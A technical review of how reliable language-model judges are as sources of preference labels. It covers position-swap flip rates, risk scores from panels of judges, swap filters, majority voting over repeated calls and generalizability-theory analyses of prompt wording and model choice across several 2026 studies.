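*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) audited four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model as judges. On LLMBar, an adversarial test of instruction following with 419 pairs, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs when the two answers were swapped, and the MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range.

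Across the eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. This is partly arithmetic, because flips pull accuracy towards 50%. If a judge flips on a share f of pairs and is right on a share a of the others, its accuracy over both orders is (1 − f)·a + f/2. The correlation also comes from only two model families on one test. It supports the claim that more accurate judges flip less, but a judge's release date is a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy, since none of the MiniMax updates changed accuracy significantly on any of the three pairwise tests.

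*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) found no steady improvement with size either. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with reference answers, Qwen3-4B flipped less often than the larger Qwen3-8B. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, keeping the summaries to similar lengths. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had the highest flip rate.

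| Judge | Material | Flip rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, S, L | Reddit summaries | 56%, 21%, 18% | Lee and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | LLMBar | 32% | Yang and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M2 to M2.7 | LLMBar | 12–15% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4B, 8B | JudgeBench | 50%, 31%, 37% | Shaik and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4B, 8B | MT-Bench (chat answers) | 38%, 17%, 17% | Shaik and colleagues |
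| GPT-OSS-120b | News summaries | 24% at lowest | Zarei and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | News summaries | 53% at highest | Zarei and colleagues |

A judge's flip rate can vary greatly with the material and even with the labels given to the answers. Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the JudgeBench pairs, letting it write more whenever it did not start with a verdict. It flipped on 51% of pairs when the answers were labelled X and Y, 70% with A and B, and 78% with 1 and 2. A published flip rate is therefore a weak guide to how often the judge will flip under another prompt.

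The direction of the effect also varies. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second position in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. In the same data, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first on one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no average preference for either position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured the second answer, choosing it more than 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

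Prompt layout explains some of these reversals. Zarei and colleagues placed the article before the summaries in one version of the prompt and after them in another. When swapping the summaries changed a judge's preference, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both orders. With the article last, it chose the second 3.6 times as often as the first. A correction estimated under one layout could therefore increase the bias under another.

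Repeating calls with the answers in the same order helps little. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons at temperature zero, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Yang and colleagues took majority votes over repeated calls to Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar at temperature 0.7. Accuracy was 46.3% with one call, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The Qwen3 judges' errors on repeated calls had correlations of .94 to .97, so extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

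### A latent model for individual labels

Flip rates describe a judge's average behaviour, whereas a developer has to decide which particular labels to trust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, approached this by fitting one model to the verdict probabilities of a whole panel of judges. For pair i, judge j and judging condition c, they write

log-odds that A wins = a_j·q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + ε

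The hidden quantity q_i is the panel's shared preference for A. The factor a_j is judge j's responsiveness, or how far its verdict moves with that shared preference, and b_j is its general tendency towards A. Changing the condition, for example by swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric, shifts every judge by δ_c and judge j by a further κ_jc. Both shifts are zero in the original condition.

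The order effect from the previous section appears here in another form. Suppose A originally comes first and judge j favours the first position by d_j in log-odds. This preference is part of b_j. After the swap it works against A, so δ_c + κ_jc = −2d_j. *DIAL* likewise estimated a separate order effect for each of its 21 judges, using more than 410,000 judgments.

Ba and colleagues derive three warning signs from the fitted model. They predict each judge's probability from the other judges' responses, so that no verdict counts as evidence for itself.

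- Ambiguity is high when the average predicted probability is close to 50%.
- Mismatch is high when a judge's own probability differs from the prediction, or is itself uncertain.
- Sensitivity is the amount by which the estimated condition effects would move the predicted probabilities.

They convert each sign to a percentile z among unlabelled reference pairs and combine the three into a risk score:

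risk = 1 − [(1 − z_ambiguity)(1 − z_mismatch)(1 − z_sensitivity)]^(1/3)

The method does not need correct answers. The sensitivity term is less specific to a pair than its name suggests, because δ_c and κ_jc are the same for all pairs. A given shift in log-odds changes probabilities near 50% the most, so the term mainly identifies pairs on which the panel is nearly undecided. The model has no term for g(pair), the extra order effect on a particular pair, so that effect goes into the error term ε. A pair with an unusually large order effect can therefore receive a low sensitivity score.

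The researchers tested how well the risk score identified wrong majority verdicts on five benchmarks. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives .5. The score's AUROC averaged .702, compared with .673 for the best simple alternative, the entropy of the panel's average probability. Majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. The error rate was 14.7% in the half of pairs with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% when entropy was used to select the half.

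That is useful for prioritizing human review, but about one in seven of the supposedly safe labels was still wrong. On Chatbot Arena, where the correct answer is a human preference, nearly one in five was wrong. The advantage over entropy was .02 to .08 on the three benchmarks that included swapped answers and under .01 on the two that did not. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from varying the conditions, though two of the three benchmarks with swapped answers had only 83 and 40 test pairs.

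The score also detected some errors among pairs with identical votes from every judge, where vote counts carry no information (AUROC .693). It helps less when all the judges share a bias under every condition, because the model then includes the bias in q_i.

### Keeping only the pairs that survive a swap

A simpler way to select labels is to judge each pair in both orders and discard it if the verdicts disagree. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trains judges of images and text, is stricter and keeps a pair only if the judge picks the intended answer in both orders. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate solutions, keeps a verdict if it is the same in both orders and otherwise picks a winner at random.

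The filter discards pairs on which the judge's preference is weaker than its order effect. For a judge at temperature zero with a preference gap Δ and an order effect b in log-odds, the verdict depends on the sign of Δ + b in one order and of Δ − b in the other. The signs agree, and the filter keeps the pair, only if Δ is larger than b in absolute size. With an order effect of 1, the filter discards every pair on which the judge's preference without the order effect would be weaker than 73%. With an effect of 3, it discards every pair below 95%. The filter therefore removes far more pairs from a strongly biased judge than from a less biased one with identical preferences.

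The discarded labels are much less accurate on average. In the JudgeBench tests by Shaik and colleagues, verdicts from a single order matched the reference on 60–69% of stable pairs and 47–51% of flipped ones. For example, if a judge flips on 37% of pairs and is right on 65% of stable pairs and 50% of flipped ones, filtering would raise the accuracy of its labels from 59% to 65% but would remove more than a third of the data.

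The remaining 35% of errors are consistent across orders, so the filter cannot remove them. It may lower accuracy if the stable preferences are wrong often enough. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs. If it was right on half of the flipped pairs, it was right on only about 45% of the stable ones. This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval around 46.3% extends to 51.1%, but the filter clearly can't make such a judge reliable.

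Verdicts that survive the swap tend to be consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but among triples whose three verdicts all survived the swap, the rate was at most 1.7%. Few triples met that condition, only 117 to 161 of 800 in the worst settings.

Zarei and colleagues compared the summaries in each pair and found that the discarded pairs, whose verdicts flipped, were hardly more alike than the stable ones, with average cosine similarities of .876 and .868. They conclude that judges rely on position when they have little else to go on. The finding is compatible with that, since two summaries can use similar words and differ in quality. But it doesn't show that the discarded pairs were near-ties with little to teach, and it means that a developer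 can't identify the affected pairs from textual similarity.

Some flipped pairs contain a real difference that the judge detected. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between an original machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. When a judge chose correctly in only one order, another model checked whether the judge's reasoning in that order had identified the flaw. The reasoning had identified it in 92.0% of these cases for Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of the most visible position effects, and in 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A swap filter would discard all these pairs, and they are hard to recover because the two verdicts alone don't show which one is based on the real flaw.

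Losing hard pairs can also weaken the reward model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Curriculum-RLAIF* that AI labels are less accurate on pairs that people find difficult. They then compared training on easy pairs alone, made by prompting for one good and one bad answer, with training on ordinary pairs labelled in both orders. The easy pairs had cleaner labels but gave a lower win rate in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Starting with easy pairs and ending with hard ones gave the best results. For LLaMA-3-8B on summaries, that sequence won 92% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the reverse sequence won 81%. The experiment did not use a swap filter, so it shows only that training without hard pairs can lower the win rate.

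A less drastic alternative is to average the soft labels from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. A pair with probabilities of 90% for A in one order and 30% in the other stays in the data with a 60% label, which trains the reward model toward a small gap between the two answers' scores. If only hard verdicts are available, a pair whose verdict flips with the order can get a 50% label. Picking the winner at random gives the same loss on average, because the loss is linear in the label, but adds noise.

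Developers can also reduce flips before filtering. Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "Equal" and had them reflect on each criterion separately. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. Disagreements included cases where the judge answered "Equal" in only one order.

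## Fifty repeated verdicts on the same question

Swapping the order of two answers takes only one extra call, so it can't show how much a judge's verdicts would vary over many calls. Abel Yagubyan measured that variation in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, using 29 questions in ten categories, including coding, mathematics and ethics. Each question came with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o, and both answers were usually good. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the answers in a random order each time, and could choose A, B or a tie. They also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, again 50 times.

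Flip rate here means the share of a judge's calls on one question that depart from its most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict) / (all votes)

If 43 of 50 calls favour A, the flip rate f is 14%, the share of calls that don't. This isn't comparable with the flip rates in the swap tests, which were shares of pairs. The chance that two calls disagree is higher than f. If A and B are the only possible verdicts, it is 2f(1 − f), or 24% in this example.

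| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate, temperature 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Questions with a majority for A | 72% | 59% |
| Intraclass correlation of a single score | .58 | .77 |

The flip rate, which is the chance that a call departs from the majority verdict on its question, averages 13.6% over both judges. Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run, but the chance that two calls disagree is higher, at about 18%, when 2f(1 − f) is applied to each question's flip rate f. Some of that disagreement is not sampling noise, because the order of the answers also changed between calls. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% even without sampling noise.

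### Most flips come from a few questions

The medians are far below the means because on many questions the verdict hardly ever flips. The study's question-by-question tables list 58 combinations of judge and question. All 50 votes agree in 25 of them, although the study's summary table gives only 18 such cases. Another 16 combinations have flip rates above 20% and account for 77% of all minority votes.

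Some of the unstable verdicts are indistinguishable from coin tosses. Fifty tosses of a fair coin rarely split evenly, so the expected flip rate is about 44%, and GPT-4o-mini had four questions at 44% or 46%. The highest flip rate, GPT-4.1-mini's 56% on one question, is above the coin-toss rate only because the judge had three options. Its most common verdict on that question was a tie, with 22 of 50 votes. Three equally likely verdicts would give a flip rate near 67%.

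Yagubyan splits the questions into 14 stable and 15 unstable ones, using an average flip rate of 10% as the cutoff. The stable questions average 2.9% and the unstable ones 23.6%. Knowledge, role play and extraction questions were mostly stable, while coding, writing and reasoning questions often weren't. This is only a rough guide because each category has just two to four questions. The pattern also differed between judges. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 39% on coding and 11% on reasoning, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 22% on coding and 32% on reasoning.

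This is a hard test because the answers are closely matched, and flip rates would probably be lower if one answer in each pair were clearly better. But two answers from the same policy are often close too, so the test resembles training in this respect. The age of the judges is a more serious limitation, since OpenAI released them in July 2024 and April 2025. Newer judges still contradict themselves. In a spot check reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language-model judge called Luna repeated its verdict on 71 of 82 rubric judgments. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each verdict, changed only about 3% of its verdicts over five passes on one test set, all in cases where its average probability was close to 50%.

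### Position bias or self-preference

GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was A on 21 of 29 questions (p = .024), which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first answer. One of the study's tables defines A as the answer shown first, but according to the limitations section, A was GPT-4o-mini's answer and B was GPT-4o's. If the limitations section is right and the order was random, A came first about half the time, so position can't explain why it won more often.

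The votes also make it unlikely that A stood for a position. Both judges chose B in all 50 calls on one reasoning question and A in all 50 calls on two knowledge questions. If position alone explained this, they would always have favoured the second place on one question and the first place on the others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including these two, and showed them every pair in both orders. One position's share of wins differed from half by only 4.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. A bias of that size might decide a close question, but ten of GPT-4o-mini's 21 majorities for A were unanimous.

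More likely, GPT-4o-mini prefers its own answers, or some feature of them such as length or layout. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the same answers on 17 questions, which is compatible with weaker self-preference, but the difference between 21 and 17 is too small to confirm that. The study also reports "significant position bias" on 24 of 29 questions for each judge. However, the test behind that count detects only whether the votes on a question differ from an even split, so a consistent preference for the better answer would also give a significant result. Reporting the votes separately for each order would have distinguished position bias from preference without any further calls.

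### Temperature, wording and the other judge

Yagubyan repeated the comparisons ten times per question at temperature zero. The mean flip rate fell by 79% for GPT-4o-mini but only 43% for GPT-4.1-mini. A little of the fall comes from using fewer calls, because a fair coin's expected flip rate is 38% over ten tosses and 44% over 50.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation in the provider's computing, such as rounding and batching. Random answer order is at least as plausible a cause, assuming the order was still randomized at temperature zero. All of GPT-4.1-mini's remaining flips came from seven questions, so the flip rate on those questions averaged about 33%, and it reached 50% on one of them. A judge that always chose the answer in the same position on those seven questions would give much the same result. Shaik and colleagues kept the order fixed and found no flips across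 repeated calls at temperature zero, though they used other judges.

Fixing the answer order doesn't always remove the flips. Ayyagari ran four Gemini and Claude judges ten times at temperature zero, always with the reference answer first. On benchmarks of paired answers, two runs disagreed on between 0.13% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 9.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of comparisons. These percentages count disagreeing pairs of runs, so they can be up to twice as high as Yagubyan's flip rate for the same votes. They are also minimum estimates, because the provider may have returned some stored responses instead of new ones. Here too, a small share of comparisons caused all the instability. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12–14% of comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. No model's overall win or loss against the reference changed between runs, because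 each result pooled at least 500 verdicts. GRPO's groups are too small to give the same protection.

For the wording test, Yagubyan used ten questions and two instructions, with 20 calls for each combination of judge, question and instruction. The majority verdict differed between the instructions in 5 of 20 cases. Some changes would occur even with identical instructions, because two sets of 20 votes on a near-even question can have different majorities. If the ten questions were typical, the flip rates from the main experiment imply one or two such changes in 20. The test also can't separate the effect of a paraphrase from that of reasoning, because one instruction asks for exactly one label while the other tells the judge to "think step by step" first.

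The two judges' majorities agreed on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was .51. Kappa is lower because both judges chose A on most questions, so chance alone would give 51% agreement. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1-mini's majority verdict was a tie. Extra calls wouldn't resolve all of the other four, because on one of them GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 calls and GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 45.

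### Repeated scores and other coefficients

The intraclass correlation for a single score was .58 for GPT-4o-mini and .77 for the other judge. For the two judges combined, 55.3% of the variance was between questions and 44.7% was between repeated scores of the same question. The repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points. Averaging three scores would raise GPT-4o-mini's reliability from .58 to .80, according to the Spearman-Brown formula.

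Two features of the data make these coefficients hard to apply to training. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and such a narrow spread of scores lowers the coefficients. Most of the stable variance is also between answers to different questions, whereas training compares answers to the same question. Within a question, the average gap between the two answers' mean scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the noise is roughly normal, scoring each answer once would rank a pair with such a gap in the same order as the judge's own mean scores only about 59–66% of the time.

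The judges picked clear winners between answers with nearly equal scores, and Yagubyan argues from this that pairwise judging creates false certainty. That doesn't follow, because the judges could have answered "tie", and when nearly every answer gets a 9 or a 10 out of ten, the scores have little room to show a small preference. The significance test also compared A's and B's scores across all questions, so it would miss real differences that favoured A on some questions and B on others.

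Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested larger open models with three runs each. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance:

| Judge | Factual consistency of summaries (SummaC) | Conversations (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .33 | .27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | .63 | .51 |
| Qwen3-32B | .79 | .56 |

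Adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the summary figures by less than .02. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of conversations. On each of the remaining conversations, at least two of the three pairs of runs must disagree, so two runs disagreed at least 26% of the time on average. That is higher than the 18% disagreement rate of Yagubyan's much-criticized small judges, though the questions were different and Qwen3-32B ran at a lower temperature, 0.6.

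An earlier attempt used McDonald's omega, a coefficient from questionnaire research. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three open judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times over. Omega treats each repeat as a questionnaire item that reflects a shared factor with strength λ and has error variance θ. If the errors are independent,

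omega = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ)

Above temperature zero, omega ranged from .42 to .80, but these values are hard to interpret. The formula gives the reliability of the sum of all 100 repeats, so by Spearman-Brown an omega of .70 would mean a reliability of about .02 for a single verdict, close to random choice. The verdicts were also letters from A to E in shuffled order, so treating them as numbers has no clear meaning.

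At temperature zero, omega was 1 for every judge and test because the repeats were identical. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" and warn against mistaking it for reliability. They also kept the answer order fixed across repeats, so any position effect counted as signal. Consistent verdicts can hide a large position bias. In a study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B at temperature zero had a test-retest reliability of .992, among the highest in the study, but also the largest position bias of the 21 judges. In its verdicts, one position's share of wins was 19 points from half.

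### How many calls a stable majority takes

Yagubyan also ran a simulation to estimate how many calls a developer needs. It drew K of the 50 verdicts at random, 500 times for each K, and recorded how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single call matched 86.6% of the time, which is one minus the mean flip rate, apart from simulation error. The match rate reached 90% at three calls, 95% at eleven and 97% at twenty.

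If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, three calls would already give 95%. The average needs eleven because of the near-even questions. For the stable questions three calls were enough, but for the unstable ones even 50 were not, a result that is possible only if the simulation could draw the same verdict more than once. The binomial distribution shows how quickly the cost rises when a judge chooses between two verdicts:

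| Long-run share of minority verdicts | Calls for a 95% chance of the right majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 40% | about 65 |
| 46% | about 420 |

The many calls needed in the last two rows would add little to training. A soft label of 54% trains the reward model toward a gap of only 0.16 between the two answers' scores, so it hardly matters which answer would win after hundreds of calls. A developer could make a few calls on every pair, use the vote share as a soft label, and add calls only where the early votes are split but not close to even. Yagubyan's minimum is ten calls at temperature zero, with the answers in random order. The curve comes from calls at temperature 1, so it doesn't support that number. At temperature zero, one call in each order would capture most of the variation.

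The curve uses the judge's own majority as its reference point, so it shows how quickly the votes settle but not whether they settle on the better answer. The study calls departures from the majority "incorrect" even though it has no gold labels. If a judge favours the worse answer in 80% of calls, adding votes makes the majority more likely to pick that answer.

Yang and colleagues modelled this effect using gold labels. If errors on repeated calls were independent, five votes from a judge that is right 80% of the time would give the right majority 94% of the time. Because judges tend to repeat their errors, Yang and colleagues gave each question its own chance q of a correct verdict, where p is the judge's average accuracy and ρ the correlation between errors on the same question:

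q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

With ρ = .7, close to the value for the MiniMax judges, five votes would be right only about 81% of the time. On LLMBar, the model's predictions differed from the observed accuracy by a median of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independent errors.

Voting can still help a little. When Haldar and Hockenmaier compared verdicts on the SummaC summaries with human labels, the majority vote of three runs beat the average single run by 2.3 points for Llama 3.1, 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. Greedy decoding, which turns sampling off, scored only 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average sampled run. They conclude that it reduces accuracy, but the difference was no more than one standard deviation between runs, so greedy decoding did about as well as a single sampled verdict. Its main drawback was missing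 the small gain from voting.

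## Prompts, models and runs in the grading of written answers

Repeated calls to the same model with the same prompt measure only sampling noise. Measuring the effects of prompt wording and choice of model as well requires a design in which every model scores every text under every wording. In a tutorial, Kishore builds such a design for rating how appropriately second-language learners phrase a request, such as asking a professor for an extension. Three models each score 120 requests from 0 to 5, five times under each of four wordings of one rubric, for a total of 7,200 ratings.

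Kishore simulated these ratings from variances chosen in advance, so the components illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Responses (signal) | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Wording | .053 | 3.3% |
| Model | .077 | 4.8% |
| Response × wording | .052 | 3.2% |
| Response × model | .154 | 9.5% |
| Wording × model | .009 | 0.5% |
| Response × wording × model | .072 | 4.5% |
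| Runs and remaining error | .108 | 6.7% |

### What agreement between runs leaves out

For any one combination of wording and model, the five runs agree closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .91 to .94. The components explain why. Wording and model don't change between runs, so their interactions with the responses count as signal:

(1.089 + .052 + .154 + .072) / (1.089 + .052 + .154 + .072 + .108) = .93

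Kishore points out that this figure generalizes only to the same wording and the same model. Anyone who would accept other wordings and models has to count those interactions as error. That leaves only 1.089 as signal, and the generalizability coefficient of a single call is .74. The dependability coefficient, which also counts differences in severity as error, is .67.

| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per response | Generalizability | Dependability |
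|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 | .91 | .87 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Adding four runs raises the coefficient by .04, while adding two models raises it by .13. Even with unlimited runs, a single combination of prompt wording and model would reach only .80. Reaching .93, the value that agreement between runs had suggested, takes about three wordings with each of three models.

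All these designs are crossed, which is not the most efficient way to use a few calls. If three calls each use a different model and a different wording, every error term shrinks to a third and the coefficient is .89, compared with .87 for three calls that use different models but the same wording. Every response must get the same three pairings of model and wording, or differences in severity will no longer cancel. The pilot study still has to be crossed to separate the effects of wording and model.

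A developer who will use only these three models can treat them as fixed. For the 12-call design, the coefficient then rises from .93 to .98 and dependability from .90 to .96, but the scores describe only this panel's preferences.

Kishore recommends six to ten wordings for the pilot, since paraphrases are easy to produce and four wordings give a very imprecise estimate of how much wordings differ in severity (95% interval .016 to .996). The interval for models is even wider, .020 to 4.136. The response-by-wording interaction has a much narrower interval, .041 to .068, because all 120 responses contribute to it, though this interval assumes that other wordings would behave like the four in the study.

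Kishore also built a preference for length into the simulated models. The average of 12 calls still passed the usual checks, including a correlation of .88 with the average of three simulated human raters. The bias appeared only in a regression that used answer length to predict the gap between model and human scores. The models gave an extra 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, about ten words.

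### Which rewordings count as the same instrument

Kishore fixes the rubric first and then varies only features that are irrelevant to it, such as the order of the descriptors, the role assigned to the model and the output format. Two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before any scoring starts. A version that adds a criterion would measure something different. If one prompt also rewards correct grammar, for example, its disagreement with the others reflects a different definition of quality, and averaging the scores would mix the two definitions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* also keeps the checklist fixed, and scores 210 responses with each of three paraphrases of the scoring instruction.

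*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) allows a narrower set of prompt changes: typos, line breaks, and synonyms for verbs and adjectives. It treats a prompt with whole sentences paraphrased, rubric items reordered or the framing changed as a new instrument, on the grounds that such changes alter outputs substantially. That suits a test of whether one fixed prompt gives stable results under trivial edits. It is too narrow a rule for preference labels, because the rewordings it excludes for their large effects are the ones that would reveal an unreliable label. Another developer with the same rubric could easily have listed accuracy before clarity, so a label that depends on the order of the criteria depends on an arbitrary choice.

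One of the two instructions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked the judge to reason first. This is a borderline case because the rubric is the same but the judge works differently, so it makes sense to treat reasoning as a separate facet.

### Disagreement between judges on real texts

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses 120 real essays by 30 American college students of Mandarin. Each student wrote two stories and two email replies for tasks from the AP Chinese exam, an advanced school-leaving test. Two trained human raters and seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every essay from 0 to 6. The models received the rubric and scored examples for each task. The design crosses students, tasks and raters, but has no facet for prompt wording or repeated runs.

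| Source | People, stories | People, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .286 | .504 | .345 | .345 |
| Task | .090 | .103 | .037 | .000 |
| Rater | .091 | .096 | .036 | .000 |
| Student × task | .093 | .297 | .130 | .433 |
| Student × rater | .059 | .054 | .094 | .021 |
| Task × rater | .000 | .004 | .070 | .188 |
| Remainder | .068 | .088 | .311 | .396 |

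The paper's text gives the models' task component for stories as .013 instead of .037, which doesn't affect the generalizability coefficients. People and models differ mainly in the remainder, which is more than four times as large for the models. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for people and .71 for models.

Those coefficients are for scores of students, but AI feedback scores individual texts. For one answer to a given question, the student-by-task component is a real difference between texts, so it counts as signal. A single model's coefficient is then .54 for stories and .65 for emails, compared with .75 and .85 for a single person. If the task were treated as random, the models' coefficients would be .39 and .29. Even .54 and .65 are below the .74 in Kishore's simulation, which suggests that the simulated judges agree more than these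 real ones did. Newer models may do better.

Adding raters didn't always make scores more reliable. For emails, one person and two models gave less reliable scores than one person and one model, because equal weighting raised the models' share of the average from half to two-thirds. Giving the less reliable raters less weight would avoid this.

The amount of disagreement also depends heavily on what the judges are rating. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven inexpensive models score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models scored the calls on 13 measures, with one fixed prompt per measure and temperature zero. The coefficients are for the average of all seven models, except on one measure, where they are for the average of five.

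| Measure | Transcripts | Models | Remainder | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74.0% | 9.9% | 16.1% | .97 | .95 |
| Uncertainty | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.9% | .90 | .65 |
| Integrity | 12.8% | 58.8% | 28.4% | .76 | .51 |
| Specificity ratio | 3.9% | 68.3% | 27.9% | .49 | .22 |
| Average of all 13 | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% | .84 | .72 |

The transcript share is also the dependability of a single model's score, so the level of one model's score is dependable for sentiment and little else. When scoring uncertainty, the models ranked the calls in a similar order but used very different parts of the scale. This difference would matter little for ranking answers, but it would make a cutoff score arbitrary.

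A more explicit rule did not produce more agreement between models. The specificity ratio is the number of names, dates, amounts and similar items divided by the number of words. The models' word counts ranged from a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Using the true counts raised the average rank correlation between models from .23 to .47, so even a clear rubric can lead to disagreement when it requires something the judge does badly.

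Newer models narrowed the gap in a test on 250 of the calls. After an upgrade to September 2026 models, the correlation between OpenAI's and Google's scores rose from .37 to .61 for the specificity ratio and from .68 to .73 for the clarity of management's answers. The correlation for sentiment was already .91 before the upgrade. Selecting scores by the models' stated confidence did not help, since agreement fell from .52 to .48 on calls where both models in a pair were relatively confident.

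### How large the wording effect is

Neither study varied the wording of the prompt, but the wording can still affect their components. If it shifts all the models' scores on a particular text in the same way, the shift adds to the signal, and if it shifts only one model's scores, the shift goes into the remainder.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had sixteen models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on four rubric items, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' errors. Each model was given a basic prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with extra detail from the rubric. They compared every rating with the teacher's value-added score, an estimate of how much more the pupils learned than expected. They put the ratings and scores on a common scale, squared the difference between them, and used a Bayesian model to split the variance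 of the squared differences.

The largest components were the remainder (.24), model × item × transcript (.19) and model × prompt × transcript (.14). Item accounted for .08, model for .07, item × transcript for .04, and prompt and transcript for .02 each. The other seven interactions were .03 or less.

These shares describe errors in predicting learning, so they are not directly comparable with shares of the ratings' own variance. For example, if a new prompt moves a rating from half a point above the value-added score to half a point below it, the rating changes by a full point but the squared gap stays the same. A second analysis, which kept the sign of the gap, gave a similar share for model × prompt × transcript (.13).

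Hardy and Kim conclude that choosing a different prompt does little to improve grading. The evidence is limited, because with only three prompts, the 95% interval for the prompt's own share of the variance runs from 0 to .58. The conclusion also concerns whether one prompt works better across all transcripts. The reliability of an individual label depends more on the interactions between prompts and transcripts, which are larger.

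| Study | Prompt versions | Same shift for every text | Shift that differs by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kishore, simulated ratings | Four, same rubric | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| Hardy and Kim, squared error | Three, with added reasoning or rubric detail | 2% | At least 16% |
| Song and colleagues | One per task | Not measured | Not measured |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | One per measure | Not measured | Not measured |

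Part of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from how much the prompts differ. For example, the detailed prompt for imprecise language explains what each rating means. If the basic prompt doesn't, the two are different instruments under Kishore's rule, and some of the 16% comes from a difference in rubric.

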